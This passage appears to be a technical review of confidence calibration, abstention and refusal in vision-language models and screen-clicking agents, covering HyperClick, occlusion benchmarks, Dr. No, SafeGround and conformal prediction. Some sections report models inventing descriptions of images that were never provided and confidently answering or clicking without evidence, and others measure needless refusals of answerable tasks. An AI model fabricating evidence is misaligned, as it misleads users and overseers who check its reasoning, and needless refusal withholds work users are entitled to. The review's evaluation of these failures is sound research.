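Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty, without checking the case in front of it. But Xiao and colleagues report AUROCs mostly between 0.7 and 0.8 within a single benchmark, so the confidence must carry some information about individual questions. The model also still receives the image when someone changes the description, and may base its confidence directly on that. Its confidence could then depend on the image even if it doesn't change with the text.

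Developers of agents still have little reason to expect low visual confidence whenever the model writes a wrong line, such as an incorrect "the total is £43.50". In the experiments, the confidence number depended only weakly on the content of the line.

### Training a click and its confidence together

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *HyperClick*, apply a Brier-style reward to screen clicks. The model outputs a position and a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns one point if the click lands inside the target's box, and up to one more for its confidence:

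*R* = 1 − (*c* − *t*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *t* is a target value. After a miss, *t* is zero, so the model earns more if it states lower confidence. Stating 0.1 earns 0.99, while stating 0.9 earns 0.19. A further reward covers the format of the reply.

After a hit, *t* depends on where in the box the click landed. It is 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges along a bell curve:

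*t* = exp(−½[(*dx* / *σₓ*)² + (*dy* / *σᵧ*)²])

*dx* and *dy* are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the box to the click. The widths *σₓ* and *σᵧ* are a quarter of the box's width and height. On a button 100 pixels wide, a click 25 pixels to the side of the centre has a target of 0.61. At the middle of the left or right edge the target is 0.14, and at a corner it is 0.02.

The confidence the model is trained to state is therefore not the probability of a hit. A click just inside the edge activates the button just as one in the centre does, but there the model scores 0.42 for stating 0.9 and almost the full point for stating 0.1. If a model always hit the button but spread its clicks evenly over it, the best constant confidence would be 0.36. The stated confidence combines whether the model has found the right control with how well it has centred the click. Deciding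 whether to click depends mostly on whether the control is right, so a developer would have to use labelled clicks to convert the confidence to a hit rate.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on about 30,000 examples. They then measured precision, the share of clicks that hit the target among those with confidence at or above a threshold. The table compares HyperClick with two versions of UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro.

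| Clicks counted | UI-TARS-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | HyperClick-3B | HyperClick-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clicks | 37.6% | 37.2% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| Confidence of at least 0.5 | 37.5% | 37.6% | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| Confidence of at least 0.75 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 37.4% | 37.5% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Confidence of at least 0.95 | 39.3% | 40.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

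Raising the confidence threshold to 0.9 changed nothing for UI-TARS, which suggests that UI-TARS gave almost every click a high confidence score. HyperClick's precision rose with the threshold, so its confidence helps separate hits from misses. The comparison somewhat favours HyperClick, because UI-TARS was not trained to state its confidence and had to do so in a second message.

The comparison omits the share of clicks that passed each threshold, so readers can't judge how useful the scores are. HyperClick-7B's 78.7% precision at the 0.95 threshold could come from half of its clicks or from a handful. The share can't exceed about 61%, because only 48.2% of all its clicks hit their targets.

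Zhang and colleagues describe the confidence as well calibrated, but the table shows overconfidence at the top of the scale. HyperClick-7B missed 21% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 0.95. These scores were also too high by the method's own target, which is zero for a miss and at most 1 for a hit, and so averaged at most 0.787 over these clicks.

The confidence reward had little effect on accuracy. HyperClick-7B hit 47.5% of the targets when the reward covered only the format of the reply, 47.7% with the reward for hits added, and 48.2% with the confidence reward as well. The largest difference is about 11 clicks out of 1,581, which could easily be chance. Replacing the bell curve with a target of 1 for any hit gave 47.7%. That version would have trained the probability of a hit directly, while lowering accuracy by half a point at most.

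HyperClick's main contribution is its confidence score. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a published accuracy of 26.8%, and most of HyperClick's improvement over that figure appeared with the format reward alone. That improvement may have come from the initial training before reinforcement learning, which used examples the model had already got right and helped it follow the reply format.

That score also varies when the model rates the same click more than once. The researchers fixed each click and had the model state its confidence eight times with random sampling. The average variance was about 0.02, which they consider very low. That is a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to move the same click across a 0.9 threshold. An agent can avoid this variation by always taking the most likely number, as the researchers did in their main tests.

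## Do models notice when an image does not contain the answer?

If a dialog covers a price, even a perfect reader could only guess it, whereas a blurred price is still on the screen but hard to read. Evidence is also missing when the requested button does not exist, when a video skips the relevant moment, or when a program fails to attach the image. When evidence is missing, the agent should abstain or get another view.

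Accuracy on answerable questions is weak evidence of whether a model will abstain when the image does not contain the answer. If every question in a test can be answered from its image, a model is not penalized for never abstaining, so it can rank first and still invent an answer whenever the evidence is missing.

### Missed and needless abstentions

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so it drops when the model answers a question it should have abstained on. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, so it drops when the model abstains on a question it could have answered.

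Suppose 20 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 30 questions, including 15 of those 20. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 50%. It has also declined 15 of the 80 answerable questions, or 19%. An evaluation has to count both the unanswerable questions a model tries to answer and the answerable ones it declines, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall but never answers a question.

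### Hidden objects and misleading viewpoints

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pictures of simulated rooms, which let them change the view without changing the room. In the occlusion test, they placed a piece of furniture between the camera and a target object and measured how much of the target still showed. They asked the models whether the target was visible, where it was, whether it was nearer than another object, and which of the two was larger.

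When less than 5% of the target was visible, the correct answer to every question except the one about visibility was "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, human reviewers kept only questions that a person could answer from the image. The test has 5,928 questions, of which 22% are unanswerable.

The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained, calculated from the published precision and recall.

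| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall | Precision | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 41.9% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 61.8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 45.5% | 50.4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 62.9% | 1% |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall. Gemini 3 Flash came closest but answered almost half of the unanswerable questions. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate model on answerable questions and answered 92% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-4o had the highest recall and the lowest accuracy, partly because it declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

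The models did well when asked only whether the target was visible. They could often tell that an object was hidden, yet many of them still answered questions about its position or size. At least part of the failure therefore comes from the decision to answer rather than from perception.

The second test used misleading viewpoints. The researchers moved the camera towards one of two similar objects, such as two chairs, so that the nearer one looked larger than it was. In 627 questions about real size, the picture suggested the wrong answer. Seven of the eight models gave that answer in 55% to 68% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 36%, mainly because it abstained more often. But misleading views made up 46.6% of the questions and 46.8% of its abstentions, so it was about as likely to abstain when the view was not misleading.

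Low recall is weaker evidence of failure here than under occlusion, because a careful viewer can sometimes work out the true sizes from the lines of a floor or wall. Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a check on real photographs. They took 35 pairs of objects, each photographed from two positions, and asked the models which object was larger. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. An object's size doesn't change when the camera moves, so for each contradiction the model gave at least one wrong answer instead of abstaining.

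### Fewer video frames

A model's confidence should fall when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames per video and then only 6. Its mean stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and the median stayed at 0.9. The mean probability of its chosen option, measured with a separate prompt, rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

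The figures support a weaker conclusion. Neighbouring frames often show much the same thing, so removing two thirds of them removes far less than two thirds of the information. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, and confidence fell by roughly the same amount, as it should if it is calibrated. When the system accepted only answers with confidence of at least 0.71, it answered 63.7% of the questions with all the frames and 53.7% with six. The error rates among accepted answers were 9.4% and 9.3%, so the threshold limited errors about equally well in both conditions.

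A variant in which the model was given only the first half of each video supports Ortiz's conclusion more strongly. With the prompt used to measure probabilities, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the mean probability fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. But most questions could still be answered from that half. A better test would use only questions whose answer lies in the deleted frames. With five options, well-calibrated confidence would then be near 20%.

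### Images that never arrived

Some models answer questions about an image even when no image is provided. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that they describe a nonexistent image that supports their answer, and that these descriptions look no different from descriptions of real images. A person checking the model's reasoning would therefore see no sign that the image was missing. Many of the answers are also correct, because the models have learned patterns in the test questions. Mentioning the dataset's name raised their accuracy. Part of a model's score on an image benchmark may therefore not depend on the images.

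In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence. On 19,004 cases from ten fields, the rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Whether a model abstains more when the image is removed can depend on the type of question. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the image from Gemini 2.5 Flash, it abstained on 79.3% of the size questions, compared with 6.7% with the misleading image. On the unanswerable occlusion questions, it abstained on 49.3% without an image and 56.0% with one.

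Miah and colleagues leave the answering model unchanged and add a separate check using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP compares the question with each patch of the image, and the system withholds the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the rate of unsupported answers to 7.5%. The detector correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs into related images, unrelated images, and blanks or noise. Its errors can let unsupported answers through, or withhold good answers when it labels a related image as unrelated.

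An agent's developer can catch a blank or missing screenshot with a few lines of code. A screenshot of the wrong window is harder to catch because it looks like a valid input. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports the same difference in models trained to tell a question's own image from others. The trained models no longer answered questions about blank images, and the questions they still wrongly answered came with wrong images of the right type. They also declined some valid images.

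### Buttons that do not exist

Of the 564 instructions in OSWorld-G, 54 name something that is not on the screen. One asks the agent to open Firefox when no Firefox icon is visible. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* that most models never refused. OpenAI's Operator and UI-TARS-72B clicked somewhere all 54 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 21 times, although its overall accuracy was 12 points lower than UI-TARS-72B's. A model that never refuses loses less than 10 points on this benchmark, so it can still have a high overall score.

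Part of the problem comes from the training data. Developers usually build a dataset by picking an element on a screenshot and writing an instruction for it, so every instruction has a target. Of the earlier datasets that *GroundGUI* (2026) compares, only Xie and colleagues' JEDI includes instructions whose target is absent. Models also learn where elements usually appear on a screen. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a close button, which a model may place near the top right corner whether or not the window has one.

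Training on more examples of absent targets does not always teach a model to refuse. Xie and colleagues added over 2.6 million by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, but their 7-billion-parameter model still refused only 4 of the 54 impossible instructions. Random pairs may be too easy because they teach a model to reject a spreadsheet instruction on a music player, but not to distinguish a mail program's icon from the Firefox icon.

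It is also not always clear that an agent should refuse. In one *VenusBench-GD* (2025) example, the instruction refers to the text "2:35 PM" in the upper right corner, but the text is in the upper left, and the correct response is defined as a refusal. Many users would prefer the agent to click the text they obviously meant.

Asking a model separately whether an instruction is feasible works much better than relying on it to decline while it looks for coordinates. In *MEGA-GUI*, Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the screenshot and asked only whether the instruction could be carried out there. They also measured how often the model needlessly refused the 510 feasible instructions.

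| Method | Impossible instructions refused | Possible instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasons first, then yes or no | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasons first, with a rule to say yes if anything suggests the task is possible | 68.5% | 3.3% |
| Reasons first, screenshot enlarged 2× | 78.0% | 5.3% |

The gap between 68.5% and 72.2% is only two of the 54 impossible instructions. All four methods show a much larger improvement over the same model without a separate check, which refused 21 of the instructions (38.9%).

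Whether 3.3% is a low rate of needless refusal depends on how often targets are missing. On the benchmark, nearly one instruction in ten is impossible, and about 69% of the refusals under the cautious rule are justified. If only one instruction in 100 were impossible, 10,000 instructions would produce about 69 justified refusals and 327 needless ones, so about five out of six refusals would interrupt the user unnecessarily.

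Another approach checks the click as well as the instruction. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) asks Qwen3-VL whether anything on the screen can carry out the instruction, and whether a red circle drawn at its chosen position is on the right element. The system abstains only if the average probability of "yes" is low. Relying on either question alone is unsafe, because the model tends to say that tiny targets don't exist and to reject clicks it can't confirm. With both checks, refusals rose from 0 to 15 of 54 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0 to 8 for the 32-billion-parameter model. *LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to inspect its own click, and rewards it for declaring an instruction infeasible when the target is absent.

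### How Dr. No changes a model's readiness to abstain

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model before it writes an answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature's weight measures how active it is. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, their main test model, the dictionary has 32,768 features per layer.

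The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write 25,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs, with "Unanswerable" as one of the four options. Only 5,000 have an answer. The rest have the wrong image, ask about an absent object, contain a false assumption or lack the correct option.
2. They run the model and keep two groups: unanswerable questions on which it chose "Unanswerable", and answerable questions that it got right.
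3. They compare feature activity at the last token of the prompt and select the three features most typical of abstaining and the three most typical of answering.
4. For each new question, they add the abstention features to the model's hidden states and subtract the answering features.

In symbols, a hidden state *h* becomes

*h* + *g* *α* (*v*ₐ − *v*꜀)

where *v*ₐ and *v*꜀ are the sums of the abstention and answering directions, each scaled to length 1, and *α* is the strength of the push. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the activity of the abstention features on the current question. By the published formula, it is 0.88 at the average activity for abstentions and 0.12 at the average for answers. The whole procedure adds about 1% to the running time.

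Hasanov and colleagues tested Dr. No on UNK-VQA, whose unanswerable questions come from altering the question or the image, and on the three parts of MM-UPD. The table shows results without and with the intervention.

| Test | Correct answers | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 37.5% → 31.5% | 33.2% → 50.3% |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 81.1% → 80.4% | 32.3% → 40.9% |
| MM-UPD, options do not fit the question | 78.8% → 77.9% | 65.3% → 77.4% |
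| MM-UPD, question does not fit the image | 76.3% → 75.1% | 78.1% → 84.6% |

On UNK-VQA, the model lost about one in six of its correct answers. This figure probably understates needless refusals, since it leaves out answerable questions that the model used to get wrong and now declines. On MM-UPD, the loss was only about one point, with a weaker intervention at an earlier layer. Only UNK-VQA and the last part of MM-UPD test for missing visual evidence, because the other two parts of MM-UPD can be solved by comparing the options with the question or with a likely answer.

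On MM-UPD, the simpler method of rejecting answers with low token probabilities did better overall than Dr. No. The benchmark pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. Averaged over the benchmark's three parts, the score was 38.4% with neither method, 44.4% with Dr. No and 48.1% with the simpler method. Dr. No scored higher only on the part where the question did not fit the image.

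### Better recognition or more reluctance?

An intervention improves recognition if it catches more unanswerable questions without adding needless abstentions. Instructions to abstain mostly just make the model more reluctant to answer, so needless abstentions rise too. When Hasanov and colleagues told LLaVA not to guess, its correct abstentions on UNK-VQA rose to 93.8%, but its correct answers fell to 6.1%. In the occlusion test, prompting GPT-5-mini to check the evidence before answering raised recall from 8.4% to 30.4% but cut accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%.

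Dr. No is more selective than such prompts. Hasanov and colleagues measure the balance between answering and abstaining with the harmonic mean of correct answers and correct abstentions. Dr. No raised this score from 35.2 to 38.7 on UNK-VQA, while random features gave 35.6, so the choice of features matters.

But the researchers came close to Dr. No's results by simply adding a constant to the model's score for "Unanswerable" on every question, which makes it more reluctant to answer without using any information about the image. The best constant gave a harmonic mean of 38.0, although the one they had selected in advance gave 36.3. At its strongest setting, Dr. No produced 29.5% correct answers and 54.4% correct abstentions, while the best constant produced 29.4% and 53.8%. Dr. No had a clear advantage only at a weaker setting. When both methods produced about 31% correct answers, Dr. No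 abstained on 50.3% of the unanswerable questions and the constant on 43.3%.

Rewording the option may achieve as much. When "Unanswerable" was changed to "The image does not provide enough information", the unmodified model gave 32.9% correct answers and 46.1% correct abstentions. The harmonic mean of these figures is 38.4, but the paper prints 34.8. With Dr. No, the figures were 25.6% and 63.0%, and their harmonic mean is 36.4, but the paper prints 38.4. Unless the accuracies are misprinted, Dr. No lowered the harmonic mean under this wording.

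The way Dr. No finds its features also points towards reluctance to abstain. The best feature separates the two groups of training questions with an AUROC of 0.998, but those groups contain only cases in which the model had already abstained or answered correctly. The feature may therefore represent whether the model is about to abstain more than whether the image contains the answer. The gate also stays nearly shut when the model shows no inclination to abstain. Dr. No can strengthen a weak inclination, which would help a model that detects that an object is hidden and answers anyway, but it can do little for a model that has not detected the problem.

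Two other results look more like better recognition, because both kinds of error fell. Enlarging the screenshot in Kwak and colleagues' feasibility check raised justified refusals from 72.2% to 78.0% and reduced needless ones from 9.9% to 5.3%. In the study of hidden objects, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of unreliable views. On new scenes with hidden objects, its accuracy rose from 53.1% to 74.6% on answerable questions and from 69.3% to 94.7% on unanswerable ones. But the new scenes came from the same simulator as the training scenes, so the model may have learned how that simulator hides objects rather than how to recognise missing evidence in general.

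## How much doubt should stop an agent, and will the promised error rate hold?

Even with a good confidence score, when an agent should stop also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A user can undo a wrong scroll in a second, while a wrong payment may be permanent. A developer can calculate the required confidence from how bad each outcome would be, or set a maximum error rate and use labelled examples to find a confidence threshold that meets it. Some methods for finding that threshold come with a statistical guarantee, which holds only if the agent's future clicks resemble the examples.

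### Weighing a mistake against an interruption

The cost rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being correct. A correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs *L*, and abstaining costs *c*, for example because the agent interrupts the user. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*L*, so acting is cheaper than abstaining when

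(1 − *p*)*L* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If a wrong payment is 50 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should pay only when its click is more than 98% likely to be right. If a wrong scroll is twice as bad as an interruption, anything above 50% is enough. If a mistake is no worse than an interruption, the agent should always act.

The penalty Whitehead and colleagues used for image questions fits the same rule. When a wrong answer loses 100 points, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a wrong answer scores 101 less, so a system should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 1 − 1/101, or about 99%.

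The rule needs a calibrated probability. HyperClick-7B, for example, missed 21% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 95%. If those clicks were payments, acting on them would cost more than 10 on average, compared with 1 for asking. A score that merely ranks clicks from least to most likely to be correct is enough only when every action has the same costs, because a developer can then try each threshold on labelled clicks and keep the one with the lowest average cost. When some clicks scroll and others make payments, the developer needs either a calibrated probability or a separate threshold for each kind of action.

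On a screen, the harm from a mistaken click (*L*) depends on where the click lands, and the agent is uncertain where that will be. *L* should therefore reflect what is next to the target as well as the target itself.

Second, the basic rule assumes that abstaining solves the problem. If the agent instead hands the click to another model that is right with probability *q*, the expected cost of handing over is *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*, and the agent should keep its own click when

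*p* > *q* − *c*/*L*

With *q* = 0.53, *c* = 1 and *L* = 50, the agent should keep any click that is more than 51% likely to be right, because the other model is hardly better. For a payment, neither model is accurate enough, so the agent should ask a person.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled clicks

The developer can instead fix an acceptable error rate and look for the threshold that lets the agent act most often within it. Suppose that at some threshold the agent accepts 300 clicks from the calibration set and 30 of them miss. The observed error rate is 10%, but another 300 clicks might include more misses, so the developer needs an upper bound on the true rate.

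The Clopper–Pearson method finds this bound by asking how high the true rate *R* could be before a result this good became implausible. With a confidence level of 95%, it solves

P(at most 30 misses in 300 clicks, if the error rate is *R*) = 0.05

The developer can state with 95% confidence that no more than about 13.3% of accepted clicks will miss, but cannot promise a limit of 10%. That promise would require at most 21 misses in the 300 clicks.

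Strict error limits require a lot of data even if the agent makes no mistakes. At an error rate of *R*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* clicks is (1 − *R*)ⁿ, so ruling out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 accepted clicks with no misses, and ruling out 0.5% takes 598. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), which used text questions, none of the tests could approve any policy at an error limit of 0.5%. The data covered 492 problems, so one answer per problem would have been too few at 95% confidence even if every answer had been correct.

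A limit on the average error is also weaker than the cost rule, because a threshold can meet the limit and still let through clicks that are too uncertain. Suppose an agent accepts 100 payment clicks, of which 90 are each 99.5% likely to be right and 10 are each 84.5% likely. On average the clicks are 98% likely to be right, which meets a 2% error limit. But each of the ten doubtful clicks has an expected cost of 7.75, so the agent should have asked about all ten.

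### How SafeGround turns scattered clicks into a score

Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, apply this approach to screen clicks. Their method needs only the positions a model outputs, so it works without token probabilities or hidden states. It computes its score in four steps:

1. The model answers the same instruction ten times with random sampling.
2. A program divides the screenshot into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and records the share of the ten clicks in each patch.
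3. It keeps only patches with more than 30% as many clicks as the fullest patch, and joins neighbouring patches into regions.
4. It scores each region by the average share of clicks per patch.

Three measures then describe how the clicks divide among the regions. *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the two highest region scores, and *p*ᵢ is region *i*'s score divided by the total.

- Top-candidate ambiguity is 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/*S*₁, which is high when two regions are almost equally popular. If there is only one region, the program uses 1 − *S*₁ or 0.1, whichever is larger.
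- Informational dispersion is the entropy of the *p*ᵢ, scaled so that an even split gives 1.
- Concentration deficit is 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², which is zero when one region has everything.

The final score is a weighted sum with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows the score for ten clicks that fall in one patch or in two separate patches, with the entropy of a single region counted as zero.

| Clicks per patch | Ambiguity | Dispersion | Concentration deficit | Final score |
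|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The score jumps between the second and third rows because of the 30% cutoff. Two clicks are 25% of eight, so the program discards them and treats the model as almost certain. Wang and colleagues also pick one of the ten clicks at random and carry it out. With an 8–2 split, the agent will click the less popular spot one time in five, with almost no recorded doubt.

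The score also doesn't depend on how far apart the regions are. Two groups of clicks with a gap between them count as two regions whether they are on the same wide button or on opposite sides of the screen.

Even so, the score ranks clicks better than a simple alternative, average token probability. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.753 for the score with Holo1.5-7B, an open model for screen control, compared with 0.698 for the alternative. For three other models that provide token probabilities, the gain was between 0.02 and 0.05. Concentration deficit, one of the three measures in the score, did as well by itself as the full score for Holo1.5-7B, but top-candidate ambiguity was the best single measure for another model, GTA1-7B.

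### Handing doubtful clicks to a stronger model

The researchers set the threshold using a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 clicks, as the calibration set. For each possible threshold, they computed the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate of the accepted clicks, and they kept the highest threshold whose bound was within the user's limit. In the remaining 1,265 tasks, the agent acted on accepted clicks and handed the others to Gemini 3 Pro.

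The table shows the share of targets the whole system hit. Gemini 3 Pro alone hit 53.28%. A dash means no threshold met the limit.

| First model | Alone | 34% limit | 38% limit | 42% limit | 46% limit | 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | 57.87% | 55.73% | 53.20% | 52.41% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | 52.73% | 52.02% | 49.25% | 47.35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 53.68% | 54.70% | 53.04% | 50.43% | 47.91% |
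| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | 54.86% | 53.60% | 51.38% | 49.17% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79% | 55.18% | 53.28% | 53.99% | 52.96% | 50.67% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | – | – | – | 53.12% | 49.96% |

The best combination, Holo1.5-7B with a 34% limit, hit 68 more targets than Gemini alone. It can beat both models because they fail on different clicks, and using the score leaves Holo many of the clicks that it handles better. The gain depends on a strict limit, and it disappeared at 50%, where Holo1.5-7B handled every click itself. Only 11 of the 27 combinations in the table beat Gemini alone, so the method doesn't reliably improve on sending every click to the stronger model.

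The allowed error rate applies only to the clicks that the first model keeps, and Gemini's clicks have no limit. The best system missed 41.34% of its targets under a limit of 34%, but this does not break the guarantee. A user who wants a limit on every action would have to let the agent decline doubtful clicks or ask a person about them.

The benefit depends on the second model being only slightly better than the first. Gemini got one attempt per target and no zoom tool, a restriction that more than halved GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same benchmark. With a much stronger second model, such as GPT-6 Astra, keeping clicks that may miss a third of the time would make the system less accurate and would only be worthwhile to save time or money.

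### Why stricter limits were out of reach

An error limit of 34% is far too loose for a payment, but SafeGround could not offer a limit close to the 2% that the cost rule requires. This is partly because a model may click the same wrong icon ten times. That miss gets the same score, 0.02, as unanimous correct clicks, so even the strictest usable threshold accepts both.

The confidence bound also makes error limits harder to meet. To guarantee an error rate of at most 34% with 95% confidence, an agent can miss at most 25 of 100 accepted calibration clicks. GTA1-7B, whose score had an AUROC of only 0.634, could not meet any of the three limits below 46%.

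Better uncertainty scores help, but not enough to meet strict error limits. Kumar and colleagues ran a related test with conformal risk control, which limits the expected error rate instead of giving a 95% bound. On ScreenSpot-v2, where most clicks hit their target, all 27 scores in their benchmark allowed a usable threshold at a 20% error limit. On ScreenSpot-Pro, only the best few did, including the two probes on hidden states.

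SafeGround at least detects this problem before deployment. If no threshold passes, the calibration program reports that the limit is unattainable. That is much safer than choosing a threshold by eye and discovering the problem after deployment.

### Testing hundreds of thresholds

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being too low. That is acceptable for one threshold chosen in advance, but SafeGround tests a new threshold for every calibration click and keeps the highest one that passes. Each test adds another chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. With 20 independent tests of bad thresholds, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

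*SafeGround* builds on *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general method for choosing such settings, which includes a correction for this problem. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it approves a threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. To keep the overall chance of a wrong approval below 5%, a developer can use either of two procedures:

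- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 300 thresholds, each test gets 0.017%, and the bound for 30 misses in 300 clicks rises from 13.3% to about 17.6%.
- Fixed-sequence testing gives each test the full 5%, but the developer must set the order in advance and stop at the first failure.

SafeGround's published algorithm tests every threshold at the full 5% level and continues after a failure. Its proof covers only a single fixed threshold, so the stated 95% guarantee does not follow for the threshold that the search selects.

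The true figure is probably much lower than 64%, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same clicks and so tend to pass or fail together. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 100 random splits, and the average error rate on the test clicks stayed below the limit for every model. But we can't tell from an average how many of the 100 splits exceeded the limit, and the guarantee allows only about five.

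A search that stops at the first failure would end at once if it started with the single most confident click, because with a 34% limit even a perfect record cannot pass until the agent has accepted eight clicks. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 examples. They also describe a version that starts at several points in the sequence and divides the 5% among them. *I-CALM* (2026) uses this version to decide when a text model should abstain, and declines every question if no threshold passes. The same correction would reduce SafeGround's coverage somewhat but would make its guarantee valid for calibration clicks drawn independently from the same kind of tasks.

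### Conformal prediction and click regions

Instead of accepting or rejecting a click, an agent can draw a region around it that is large enough to contain the target at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction finds the necessary size from a calibration set. (Robotics researchers use it to build sets of possible actions.)

Suppose a developer has 99 calibration clicks and wants 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of regions contain the target, not that the agent acts in 90% of cases. The developer sorts the distances from each click to the centre of its target and uses the 90th smallest as the region's radius. A new click's distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. More generally, with *n* calibration clicks and an allowed failure rate *α*, the radius is the distance whose position in the sorted list is (*n* + 1)(1 −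 *α*), rounded up.

This argument requires only that the new click and the calibration clicks are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds regardless of how accurate the model is or how its errors are distributed. A poor model still gets valid coverage, but its regions are large.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in Argus, their benchmark of confidence signals. For 90% coverage, the open models needed a radius of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, a disk with a radius of 833 pixels can fill about a quarter of the area, and one with a radius of 1,547 pixels is taller than the screen. These radii are so large because the disk must reach the target in nine cases out of ten, while the models miss 42% to 73% of the targets, often by a long way.

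A single radius also treats every click as equally uncertain. To shrink the regions, the researchers divided each calibration distance by an uncertainty score and took the 90th percentile of the results. If that percentile is 2, a click with an uncertainty of 50 pixels gets a radius of 100, and one with an uncertainty of 400 gets a radius of 800. The table gives the average radius for 90% coverage.

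| Model and dataset | Same radius for all clicks | Radius scaled by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 px | 481 px |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 px | 620 px |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 px | 900 px |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 px | 1,076 px |

Coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target for the open models, but the regions remained far too large to identify a button. At best, they narrow down where to look again. An agent also can't safely treat a small region as a signal to click, because the 90% coverage applies to all clicks together, not to the subset with small regions.

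For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, coverage with a single radius was 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%, slightly below the targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the calibration clicks differed from the test clicks, but they split the clicks at random, which should make the two groups exchangeable. Another possible cause is their published formula, which uses the plain 90th percentile without the *n* + 1 correction. With 60 calibration clicks, that formula would give average coverage of 54/61, or 88.5%. With 300, the shortfall would be negligible, so this explanation works only if the calibration set was small.

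### When the deployed agent differs from the calibrated one

Exchangeability fails if anything that affects the scores changes after calibration, even if the tasks stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice text questions, with a coverage target of 90%. They changed only the numerical precision of the models' weights and the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens.

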